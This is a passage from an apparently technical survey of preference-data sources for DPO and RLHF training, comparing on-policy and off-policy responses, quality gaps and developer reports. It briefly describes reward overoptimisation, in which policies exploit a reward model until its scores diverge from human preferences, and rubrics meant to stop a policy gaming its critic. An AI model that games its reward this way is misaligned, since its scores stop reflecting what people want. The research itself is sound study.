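Distance from the policy can't explain all of these results, because closer responses were not always better. The lightly trained Mistral and Zephyr did not gain most from their own responses, and replacing SafeRLHF's rejected responses with the policy's own doubled attack success. A mixture of sources also outperformed either source alone.

Response quality alone doesn't explain the gains either. Qwen2.5-72B's responses scored higher than Gemma's, and Llama-3's were better than UltraFeedback's, but in both cases training on the better responses produced the smaller gain.

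Distance and quality together explain much more. The *InCo-DPO* experiments with Gemma are the clearest evidence because Wang, Li and colleagues also tested a version in which Gemma rewrote the 72B model's responses in its own words.

| Who wrote the responses | Average reward | Consistency weight | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% |
| Gemma, rewriting Qwen2.5-72B's response | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% |
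| Gemma, continuing Qwen2.5-72B's first few tokens | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% |
| Gemma alone | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% |

The win rate rises as the responses move closer to the policy in the top three rows, where quality is almost constant. In the bottom two rows, closeness is almost constant, and the better responses give the higher win rate. The win rate for the rewritten responses also improved much more, to 75.7%, with a version of the DPO loss that gives less weight to responses the policy is unlikely to write. This is further evidence that their distance from the policy had lowered the win rate. The four versions differ in other ways, including the sampling temperature, so the table shows a general pattern but doesn't measure the trade-off precisely.

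This trade-off would also produce the reversal between weak and strong policies. An outside model's responses are worth using when their higher quality outweighs the harm from their distance from the policy. Qwen2.5-72B's responses had an average reward 0.004 higher than Gemma-2-9B's and 0.007 higher than Llama-3-8B's, and training on them scored 2.6 and 1.2 points lower, respectively, than training on the policy's own responses. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the two sources were practically tied, at 50.7% and 50.4%. For the lightly trained Mistral, the 72B model's responses did better.

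Some of the results also depend on how useful the contrast within each pair is. Zephyr learned more from UltraFeedback's varied pairs than from Llama-3's, which were better but more uniform. The GPT-4o recipe had the strongest contrast, but the contrast was in who wrote the responses, and the recipe produced some of the least safe policies. A mixture adds contrasts that neither source contains, which may be why it does best. Kim and colleagues' theoretical result on mixed batches is consistent with this.

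Task type is the weakest of the three explanations. The reversals between Mistral and Gemma, and between Zephyr's two rounds, occurred on the same benchmark with the same kinds of requests, so task type can't explain them. The source of the responses may still matter more for some tasks. The policy's own responses did better on mathematics and code, and PPO's largest gains over DPO were in similar areas. Wang and colleagues' contrast between safety and general ability is less informative because they measured safety on text the policy wrote and general ability on multiple-choice questions.

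None of the fixed-prompt experiments included human-written responses. Human text is usually very different from what a policy would write, and its quality varies widely. Judging by the results with other models' responses, human text should help most when the policy is weak and when people wrote both responses in a pair.

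## Experiments on the quality ceiling: learning from responses weaker than the model

A model trained to imitate a source's responses generally cannot surpass that source, but this limit doesn't apply to training on comparisons between responses. A policy may therefore learn something useful from off-policy responses worse than its own, so the weakness of aya-3B's responses isn't enough reason to rule them out as training data for EuroLLM without running an experiment.

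### Examples and directions

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$ over the source's responses. If the source's distribution is $\mu$, the minimum is at $\pi=\mu$, so responses sampled from a perfect imitator are, on average, as good as the source's. This ceiling applies only to sampled responses. If a source gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong answers, an imitator that always outputs its most likely answer is right every time.

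A preference pair contains a direction as well as two examples. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

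The formula doesn't require the labels to follow the Bradley-Terry model. It multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by a ratio, and that ratio can be higher for good responses even if both sources are poor.

Suppose every response is either right or wrong, and the policy starts out right 70% of the time. The developer labels one source's response as chosen in every pair without checking it. With β at 1, the results are:

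| Chosen source is right | Rejected source is right | Policy after imitating the chosen source | Policy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 84% |
| 70% (the policy itself) | 50% | 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 70% (the policy itself) | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |

If the source of the chosen responses is correct 50% of the time and the source of the rejected ones 30%, then only the chosen response is correct in 35% of pairs, and only the rejected one in 15%. DPO multiplies the policy's odds of being correct by 35/15, or 2.33, regardless of its initial odds. If both sources are equally accurate, the ratio is 1 and the policy learns nothing, even if their accuracy is high.

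Pan and colleagues interpret their formula as a limit on DPO: one can't expect the trained policy to write much better responses than the chosen ones. In their example, where β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the result is exactly $\pi_w$, but the formula implies no such limit in general. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) shows that even when the chosen responses come from the reference policy, there is a distribution of rejected responses from which DPO recovers the target policy. Finding that distribution exactly would require already knowing the target policy, so the result shows that recovery is possible but doesn't provide a practical method.

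The example also assumes that the policy learns what makes an answer right and doesn't take the authorship shortcut.

### Weak pairs and a stronger policy

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on language models. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model with a Chatbot Arena rating above 1100, including those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The best remaining source, Vicuna-33B, was rated 1091, compared with 1176 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, either by imitating the chosen responses or by running DPO on the pairs. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks.

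| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Imitation of the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Imitating the weaker responses lowered the 8B model's score by nearly 8 points, as expected under the ceiling claim. DPO on the same responses produced a gain of 0.6 points. That gain is small, and GPT-4's scores still determined which response was chosen, so only the responses were weak, not the preference labels.

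In another experiment, Geng and colleagues had the 8B model and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer the same 50,000 prompts. Instead of using a judge, they always labelled the 8B model's answer as chosen, so no chosen response was better than what the policy could already write. DPO on these pairs raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, while training the model to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain would mean little alone, but the drop with reversed labels suggests that it matters which model's answer is labelled as chosen.

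The main experiment started from Tulu-3-8B-SFT and replaced the Tulu 3 recipe's preference data, which relies on models of up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. For each of about 265,000 prompts, a small model wrote the chosen response and an even smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one. The averages now cover eleven benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Rejected model's own average | Policy after DPO |
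|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Tulu 3's own pairs | Various models | Various models | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead over Tulu 3's data is too small to be meaningful, since Geng and colleagues, like Tulu 3's developers, picked the best of several random seeds. Matching the performance of Tulu 3's data is still striking, because GPT-4o rated that data's chosen responses 4.44 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for the 3B model's.

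A source that is weaker than the policy on average can still be stronger on particular tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, twice the policy's initial 31.2, so the policy's rise to 42.6 doesn't show that a policy can surpass its source. The evidence is clearer where the trained policy outscored its source. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2 and the policy 76.0, yet training on that model's responses as the chosen ones raised the policy's score to 79.8. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the policy started at 12.2 and Qwen 2.5 3B scored 17.8, and the trained policy reached 36.1.

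Since model size determined every label, the policy could learn the authorship shortcut from these pairs. Wang and colleagues had also labelled by source when they paired GPT-4o's responses with the policy's own, and their policies became much less safe. Geng and colleagues' result may differ because their rejected responses came from a third model, so DPO did not train the policy against its own way of writing. Their two source models also belonged to one family and probably wrote in similar styles. When GPT-4o relabelled the best dataset, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, close to the 63.4 from the size rule.

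### An argument from logistic regression

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the result for linear classifiers. Inputs are drawn from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, and the true label depends on which side of a plane an input falls. The student and its two teachers also classify inputs with planes. A classifier's error rate is the angle between its plane's direction and the true one, divided by 180 degrees, so a classifier that is 80% accurate is 36 degrees off.

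The student learns to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse teacher's. Where the teachers agree, the two halves of the update cancel. The average update therefore points along the difference between the teachers' directions, $\theta_c-\theta_r$, each scaled to length 1. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher make with the truth. Let $e_0$ and $e_\Delta$ be the parts of the student's direction and of $\theta_c-\theta_r$ that are perpendicular to the truth. Training improves the student at first if

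$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;-\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_\Delta\rangle\;>\;0$$

The left-hand term is the useful signal, and it is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are worse than the student. The other term measures how much the teachers' mistakes reinforce the student's. Random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this term is usually small. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs help once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

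The gain can be tiny, though. If all three classifiers make unrelated mistakes, the student in this example peaks at 80.2%. Further training in the same direction eventually lowers it to 57%, below both teachers, because the teachers' mistakes accumulate along with the signal. If the two teachers err in the same direction but the student does not, most of the teachers' mistakes cancel in the subtraction, and the student can reach about 87%. This may partly explain why two models from one family make a good pair.

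The theorem's assumptions favor the method: the student can represent the true rule, training stops at the right moment, and the teachers' mistakes are unrelated to the student's. But language models learn from much the same web text and often have the same misconceptions. If one of the student's misconceptions is stronger in the better teacher than in the worse one, the part of the update related to that misconception makes the student worse.

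### How good the chosen response has to be, and how large the gap

Geng and colleagues also built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and measured the quality gap in each pairing as the difference between the two models' average scores. The policy's performance rose as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

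The absolute quality of the chosen responses mattered mostly when it was low. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is 11 points weaker than the policy on average, gave a smaller gain than its gap would predict. Once the model that wrote the chosen responses was about as good as the policy, using a better one added little. This fits the *InCo-DPO* result that a 72B model's responses gave Gemma no advantage over its own. Imitation, as the ceiling claim predicts, helped only when the source was stronger than the policy, and better sources gave larger gains.

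The chosen response therefore appears to need some minimum quality, though the evidence comes from a single source model. Training on high-quality responses can also fail when the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses is small. When the 72B model's responses were chosen over those of the 32B or 14B model, the policy ended up worse than it started. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of responses far better than the policy's own.

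Starting from the same checkpoint, Pan and colleagues reach a different conclusion. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to sort responses to UltraFeedback prompts into five quality tiers. When they kept the best response as the chosen one and raised the rejected one from the worst tier to the second-best, the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate fell only from 36.5% to 33.6%. When they kept the worst response as the rejected one and lowered the chosen one from the best tier to the second-worst, it fell from 36.5% to 25.8%. Lowering the chosen response also narrows the quality gap within each pair, so they built six more datasets to vary the chosen response's quality and the gap separately.

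| Average reward of chosen response | Average gap in reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% | 81.3% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% | 80.5% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% | 80.8% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% | 80.5% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% | 78.0% |

Widening the gap substantially while keeping the chosen responses fixed added 0.8 to 1.4 points, whereas improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap nearly constant at about 3.5 added 8.7. This is the best evidence that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than the gap.

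Pan and colleagues' experiment conflicts with Geng and colleagues' results less than it seems to. Both groups find that widening an already clear gap helps little, and even the narrowest gap in the table, 1.34 points, is clear, since it corresponds to 79% agreement under Bradley-Terry. Pan and colleagues therefore didn't test gaps near zero, where Geng and colleagues' policies got worse.

The real disagreement is over whether chosen responses keep helping as they improve beyond the policy's own level. The benchmarks may explain part of this disagreement. A gain of 8.7 points on AlpacaEval raises an eleven-benchmark average by only 0.8, so Geng and colleagues could see a plateau even if chat quality improved. Some of UltraFeedback's lower tiers may also lie below the policy's level, where both groups expect quality to matter. But with the 3B model's responses, the same checkpoint reached 36.1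 on AlpacaEval, about as high as with Pan and colleagues' best tier. The datasets differ in size and prompts, but strong chosen responses evidently aren't necessary for a high score.

Wide gaps may also help because the labels are more often right. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compares three sets of 5,000 pairs, grouped by the difference between the scores a language model gave the two responses. Pairs with a difference of at least 3 led to better instruction-following than pairs with a difference of 1, by 1.4 to 2.4 points on six measures. The proposed explanation is that an occasional scoring error can reverse a narrow preference but rarely a wide one.

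### Nothing in the pairs marks where to stop

The same extrapolation that lets a policy surpass its sources can also make it overshoot. Geng and colleagues showed both effects in a test with bold headings. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for responses with an exact number of headings, then trained the same model on those responses. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings on new prompts that asked for bold sections without giving a number.

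| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitation of responses with 2 | 2.9 |
| Imitation of responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| Imitation of responses with 9 | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to another with 3 | 6.1 |

If the goal is more headings, DPO succeeded spectacularly with examples that had fewer than the model's usual number. But in the printed sample, the trained model turned nearly every word into its own heading. Pairs of three over two are equally consistent with a reader who wants as many headings as possible and one who wants exactly three. (Imitating responses with nine headings also overshot, so imitation doesn't always stop at its source either.)

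Such an overshoot requires little confidence. Suppose the number of headings follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5.9, and training multiplies a response's odds by 13.75 for each heading it contains. The mean then rises to 5.9 × 13.75, or about 81. With β at 1, this corresponds to a policy that assigns only a 93% probability to three headings being better than two.

Fresh on-policy pairs could correct the error, since a labeller could then prefer a response with 12 headings to one with 20. The policy can therefore learn which way to change from weak off-policy pairs, and on-policy pairs can show when it has changed enough.

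A quality gap also combines many differences, and the stronger model may be worse on some of them. Qwen 2.5 3B is better than the 1.5B model on most benchmarks but easier to jailbreak, with a resistance score of 57.6 compared with 71.1. After training on pairs that favoured the 3B model, the policy's own resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues attribute this drop to the 3B model's lower resistance. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, and training on that pair still lowered the policy's resistance to 82.0. Tulu 3's own data lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suggest that the prompts, which all these datasets share, may be at fault.

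### Olmo 3: a stronger source that imitation could not use

The Allen Institute for AI applied the method to its Olmo 3 models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). For the versions that reason before they answer, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, both including their reasoning. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter development checkpoint, with averages over ten benchmarks.

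| Model | Average | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, the chosen source | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, the rejected source | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Starting checkpoint | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After imitating the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

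Imitating the source's responses lowered every score, even though the source scored 13 points higher than the policy on average, so a quality ceiling can't be the cause. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the checkpoint had already learned from better reasoning examples than these. A source's benchmark score is evidently a poor guide to what a model can learn by imitating its responses.

DPO produced a gain from the same responses, but the IFEval score fell by 4.5 points, even though the chosen source scored 25 points higher than the rejected one on that test. The policy therefore doesn't improve on everything the chosen source does better. Ettinger and colleagues also report that making the rejected responses as weak as possible gave a useful signal, but the table has no run with a stronger rejected source to test this.

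Pairing a larger model's response with a smaller model's gives one consistent contrast. For the Olmo 3 models that answer directly, the training data also included pairs in which a language model had judged responses from a varied pool of models, and the two kinds of pairs gave complementary gains. Such a pool was harder to assemble for the reasoning versions because few open models reveal their reasoning.

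### Restoring the gap in on-policy pairs

Two samples from one policy are often close in quality, and the gap shrinks as the policy becomes more consistent.

One way to widen the gap is to keep strong outside responses as the chosen ones and sample only the rejected ones from the current policy. Pan and colleagues show that this largely brings back imitation, ceiling included. When β is small and the implicit rewards are close, the DPO gradient is approximately

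$$-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w\sim\pi_w}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The average on the right is zero, because a policy's probabilities sum to one and raising some must lower others. Only the gradient for imitating the chosen responses remains. In the experiments, this form of DPO reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval with UltraFeedback prompts and plain imitation reached 35.8%, with similar results on the other benchmarks. Adding smaller amounts of on-policy data to ordinary off-policy pairs was more useful. With 10% on-policy data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

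Best-against-worst selection keeps both responses on-policy. The developer samples $n$ responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the top one with the bottom one. If the rewards are normally distributed and the scores are exact, the expected results, in standard deviations of the reward, are:

| Samples per prompt | Best response, above the average | Gap between best and a random other | Gap between best and worst |
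|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.45 | 2.33 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.63 | 2.85 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.88 | 3.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.38 | 4.68 |

If a consistent policy's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, two random samples differ by 0.56 points on average, and a labeller shown a gap of that size picks the better one 64% of the time. The best and worst of 16 samples differ by 1.77 points on average, and at that gap the labeller is right 85% of the time.

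Selection also raises the quality of the chosen response, so a gain from selection doesn't show that the gap alone is responsible. Pan and colleagues cite a comparison by Khaki and colleagues in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. Since the chosen response is the same in both cases, this result suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing a better response once the gap is wide enough.

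Real scores contain errors, so picking the highest and lowest favours responses that the reward model overrates or underrates. If errors account for half the variance of the scores, the true gap between the apparent best and worst of 16 is about 2.5 standard deviations instead of 3.5. That is still far larger than the typical gap between two random samples, provided the errors are random. A systematic bias, such as one towards length, would introduce the same flaw into many pairs.

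The lowest-reward response may not be the best choice for the rejected one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) tested 21 ways of combining responses from different parts of the reward distribution and found it critical to take the rejected response from about two standard deviations below the prompt's average. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of 30 samples lies near that point, so this rule differs from taking the worst response mainly when there are more samples or when a few responses fail completely.

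A selection rule can only use differences that exist among the samples. If all 16 sampled answers make the same mistake, the developer needs another source that sometimes avoids it, even if that source is the weaker model overall.

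## What developers report from their own training runs

Most of the experiments so far used small policies and took their labels from a gold reward model or a judge. Developers have also published accounts of their own training runs, some with tens of thousands of human labels. They usually change the data, settings and labelling instructions together, so most of these accounts don't show which change mattered. But two of the older accounts include a controlled comparison of old and fresh responses using human labellers.

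### Labels before training or during it

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues ran an early test of this kind at OpenAI, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on two summarisation tasks and two style tasks, which involved continuing a book passage in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive way. For each prompt, a labeller picked the best of four responses.

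In the offline version, the original language model wrote every response, and the researchers fitted the reward model once. In the online version, labellers kept judging responses from the current policy while PPO ran, and the researchers refitted the reward model 19 more times, always from scratch on all the labels so far. By the halfway point of PPO, they needed three quarters of the labels they planned to collect during the run, and they paused training if the labellers fell behind.

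| Task | Labels in each version | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |
| Cheerful continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit summaries, which doesn't match the 64% in its detailed results.)

This comparison is controlled, since both versions had the same number of labels. Each summarisation figure rests on 1,024 articles with three judges apiece, so sampling error can't explain the difference. Variation between training runs is a bigger worry. On Reddit summaries, a policy trained online with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against one trained online with 30,000. More labels shouldn't make a policy worse, so a gap of that size probably came from luck in a single run. The advantage of online labels isn't much larger than that gap,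 but it appeared on both datasets, which makes it more believable.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks showed no difference because they need very little data. The policies also could not drift as far from the original model, because the researchers held the KL divergence at 10 for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text, and each continuation was only 24 tokens long. A reward model fitted to the original model's text was therefore probably still accurate.

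The online summaries won in a way the researchers had not intended. The policy copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they also preferred a copy of the post's first three sentences 97% of the time. Labellers agreed with the researchers on the best of four Reddit summaries only 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

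Copying kept the summaries accurate. Of 30 Reddit summaries, 26 contained no unsupported statement, compared with 8 of 30 from a supervised baseline. Copying may also have given labellers a quick way to check accuracy. Either way, labels on the newest responses couldn't correct the copying, because the labellers liked it.

Ziegler and colleagues also found the online system hard to run. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or PPO broke all three. By the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains.

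### Human summaries and policy samples in one dataset

OpenAI's next summarisation project followed this advice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sent large batches of comparisons to labellers and retrained on everything collected so far. For each Reddit post, they drew summaries from the current policy, the starting checkpoint, various baseline models and the person who wrote the post. They also supervised the labellers much more closely. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another (73%).

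Human-written responses rarely appear in preference data, but they were a regular source in this project. Labellers judged every pair, so a human summary could lose. They preferred the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time, after an adjustment for length. Every run included the human summaries, so the project doesn't show what they contributed. It also had no controlled comparison of response sources or of successive batches.

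Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, for a total gain of only about 3 points. When both summaries came from policies trained on human feedback, the reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time. Such summaries are often close in quality, so people would disagree about many of them too.

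They also used human judges to confirm the overoptimisation that other groups have simulated with gold models. Using an earlier version of the reward model, they trained policies under progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

### Anthropic's weekly rounds

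In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic explained that they regenerated responses because their reward model was less reliable at high scores. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, traces the problem to the training responses, which came from the initial model and mostly earned low scores. Such training data contains few pairs that compare a good response with a very good one, and PPO moves the policy towards responses of that quality.

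Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected three datasets of comparisons. The responses in the base dataset came mostly from a model with no preference training. For the second dataset, they used best-of-n sampling to pick the responses that labellers saw. The responses in the third came from policies already trained with RLHF. About once a week, they added the new comparisons to the old ones, then trained a new reward model and policy. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, they collected data from several snapshots of the policy at once, including some from earlier rounds.

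The first results favoured the weekly rounds, but Bai and colleagues pointed out that the newer policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings, including a reward model that could process twice as much text. So they ran a controlled comparison with identical settings, training one policy on about 44,000 base comparisons and the other on the same number split evenly among the three datasets. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

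This is the strongest evidence from human labels that the source of the responses matters, because the total number of labels was fixed. But it doesn't separate the effects of the two newer datasets. Best-of-n samples from an older model also score highly, and they might have produced much of the gain without any regeneration. The best-performing dataset also kept a third of its comparisons from the oldest source, so the result supports adding fresh responses to old ones rather than replacing them. Wolf and colleagues found a similar result in their simulated rounds.

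### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta also collected preference data in rounds. According to its *Llama 2* report (2023), a reward model can quickly lose accuracy if it isn't trained on responses from the newest policy. Meta's annotators therefore compared responses from the latest chat model before each new round of tuning. They made more than a million comparisons in total.

The warning is plausible, but Meta published no controlled test of it. The nearest evidence is that Meta's reward models beat all the others on Meta's own test sets, whose responses came from Llama 2-Chat. The others had never been trained on Meta's data, so the lead could also come from familiar prompts or labelling guidelines. Meta also argues that a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model, all else being equal. Malik and colleagues' PPO results cast some doubt on this, because the reward model with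 the top benchmark score barely improved the policy.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta again collected new comparisons in each round for Llama 3. Meta deployed several models at once and took the two responses to each prompt from different models. Because at most one response in a pair could come from any given policy, none of these pairs is on-policy by the strict definition.

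Comparing responses from different models has a practical benefit, because two samples from one policy are often too alike for a model to learn much from the comparison. Meta's annotators also rated how strongly they preferred the chosen response on a four-level scale, and Meta trained only on pairs in the top two levels. Pairs from different models would presumably pass this filter more often. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available at the time but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches, so the policy learned from more recent responses than the reward model did.

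*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that annotators could also improve the chosen response, by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore have three responses, with the edited one ranked above the chosen one and the rejected one last. An edit can add something the policy would almost never write while leaving most of the text in the policy's own style. InCo-DPO gets a similar mix by using a larger model's opening tokens.

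The ranking places every edited response above the original, even if other annotators would prefer the original. When Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small improvements to summaries, other people preferred the edited version only 84.1% of the time. If that rate carried over, another annotator would dispute the label on about one edited pair in six. A reward model might also learn to recognise signs of editing, much as it might learn to recognise authorship from StoryAlign's rewritten stories. Meta reports no comparison with and without edits, so the size of any benefit or harm is unknown.

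Pairs made up of a summary and a version with small human edits are useful for testing reward models. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model preferred the edited summary 82.8% of the time overall, almost as often as people did. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people, which revealed a bias towards length that the overall figure hid.

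### Iterating without new human labels

Open developers can rarely pay for new human labels in every round. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes a loop that instead uses a preference model trained on open datasets. The loop starts from existing preference data. In each round, the developer trains the policy with DPO on the data so far, samples new responses, uses the preference model to pick the better ones, and adds the new pairs to the dataset.

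With Llama-3-8B as the base model, the loop reached 29.1 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 22.4 for offline DPO and 5.6 for the starting checkpoint. The loop's 6.7-point lead over offline DPO is large, but the offline run used an existing dataset, so the two runs differ in prompts and labels as well as in the source of the responses. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the lead came from fresh responses. The loop also never trains the preference model on labeled responses from the policy, so it can't correct that model's mistakes.

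*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, makes a more direct comparison. The team used DPO to train their 8-billion-parameter starting checkpoint on pairs that included its own responses and on pairs written entirely by other models. Including its own responses raised the average benchmark score, and the final recipe combines both kinds of pair. GPT-4o judged the responses, so a response's source didn't determine its label, unlike in the recipes where Wang and colleagues always preferred GPT-4o's text.

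The "on-policy" pairs that Lambert and colleagues describe compare a response from the starting checkpoint with one from another model. Only one response in each pair is the policy's own, so the pairs are on-policy only in a loose sense. They also didn't regenerate the responses as the policy changed. The comparison therefore supports mixing in the starting checkpoint's responses, but it can't show the effect of refreshing them.

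Tulu 3's developers published scores measured after each stage of training for their largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. In the final stage, the policy writes its own responses and earns a reward only if a program can verify the answer.

| Benchmark | Starting checkpoint | After DPO | After training on verified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, without safety | 76.3 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
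| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO greatly improved chat performance but made mathematics worse, and the last stage then raised mathematics above its level before DPO. This resembles the difference Ivison and colleagues found between PPO and DPO, but the last stage changes the prompts, the loss function and the reward as well as the source of the responses.

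### Who refreshes the reward model now

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a critic that changes along with the policy. Kimi K2 writes several responses to an open-ended prompt, then acts as its own critic by comparing them in pairs against written rubrics. Some rubrics are meant to stop the policy from exploiting the critic. The company's announcement of the model gives writing a research report as an example of a task that needs this critic, because no program can check the result.

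Moonshot first trained the critic on a mixture of open and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, it keeps updating the critic on the current policy's responses, but only those to prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The labels for these responses are reliable, and Moonshot expects the critic's improved judgement to carry over to creative writing and other subjective tasks. However, these labels would not reveal a new recurring flaw in the policy's fiction.

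Moonshot reports broad improvements, including in creative writing and in understanding what users want, and attributes them to the whole arrangement. It says only that it updates the critic "continuously" and reports no run with a frozen critic, so the effect of refreshing the critic is unknown. In the closest controlled test, Aggarwal and colleagues found that training on the policy's own mathematics responses helped a strong judge but not a judge of the same size as the policy. K2 judges itself, but it has a trillion parameters and is far more capable than the 1.7-billion-parameter model in that test. Moonshot released a successor, *Kimi K3*, in July 2026.

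*GLM-5* (2026) describes another large Chinese model, trained with three kinds of reward: fixed rules, reward models that score the outcome, and generative reward models. A policy that exploits one of them may still lose points on another. The developers also add responses by human experts as examples of natural style, because they don't want to rely only on model-written text. Sampling from the policy can't supply a style that the policy never produces. The paper describes this practice without publishing a comparison.

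The responses in open preference datasets aren't matched to a particular policy. The 17 models that wrote the responses for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) were popular in August 2024, nine months before the dataset came out, and three to five people judged each pair. During the work on *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers replaced their weaker labelling models with newer ones such as GPT-OSS-120B, which improves the labels but doesn't bring the responses any closer to a particular policy. They could hardly match the responses to one policy, because many different developers will use the resulting reward model on policies that don't exist yet.

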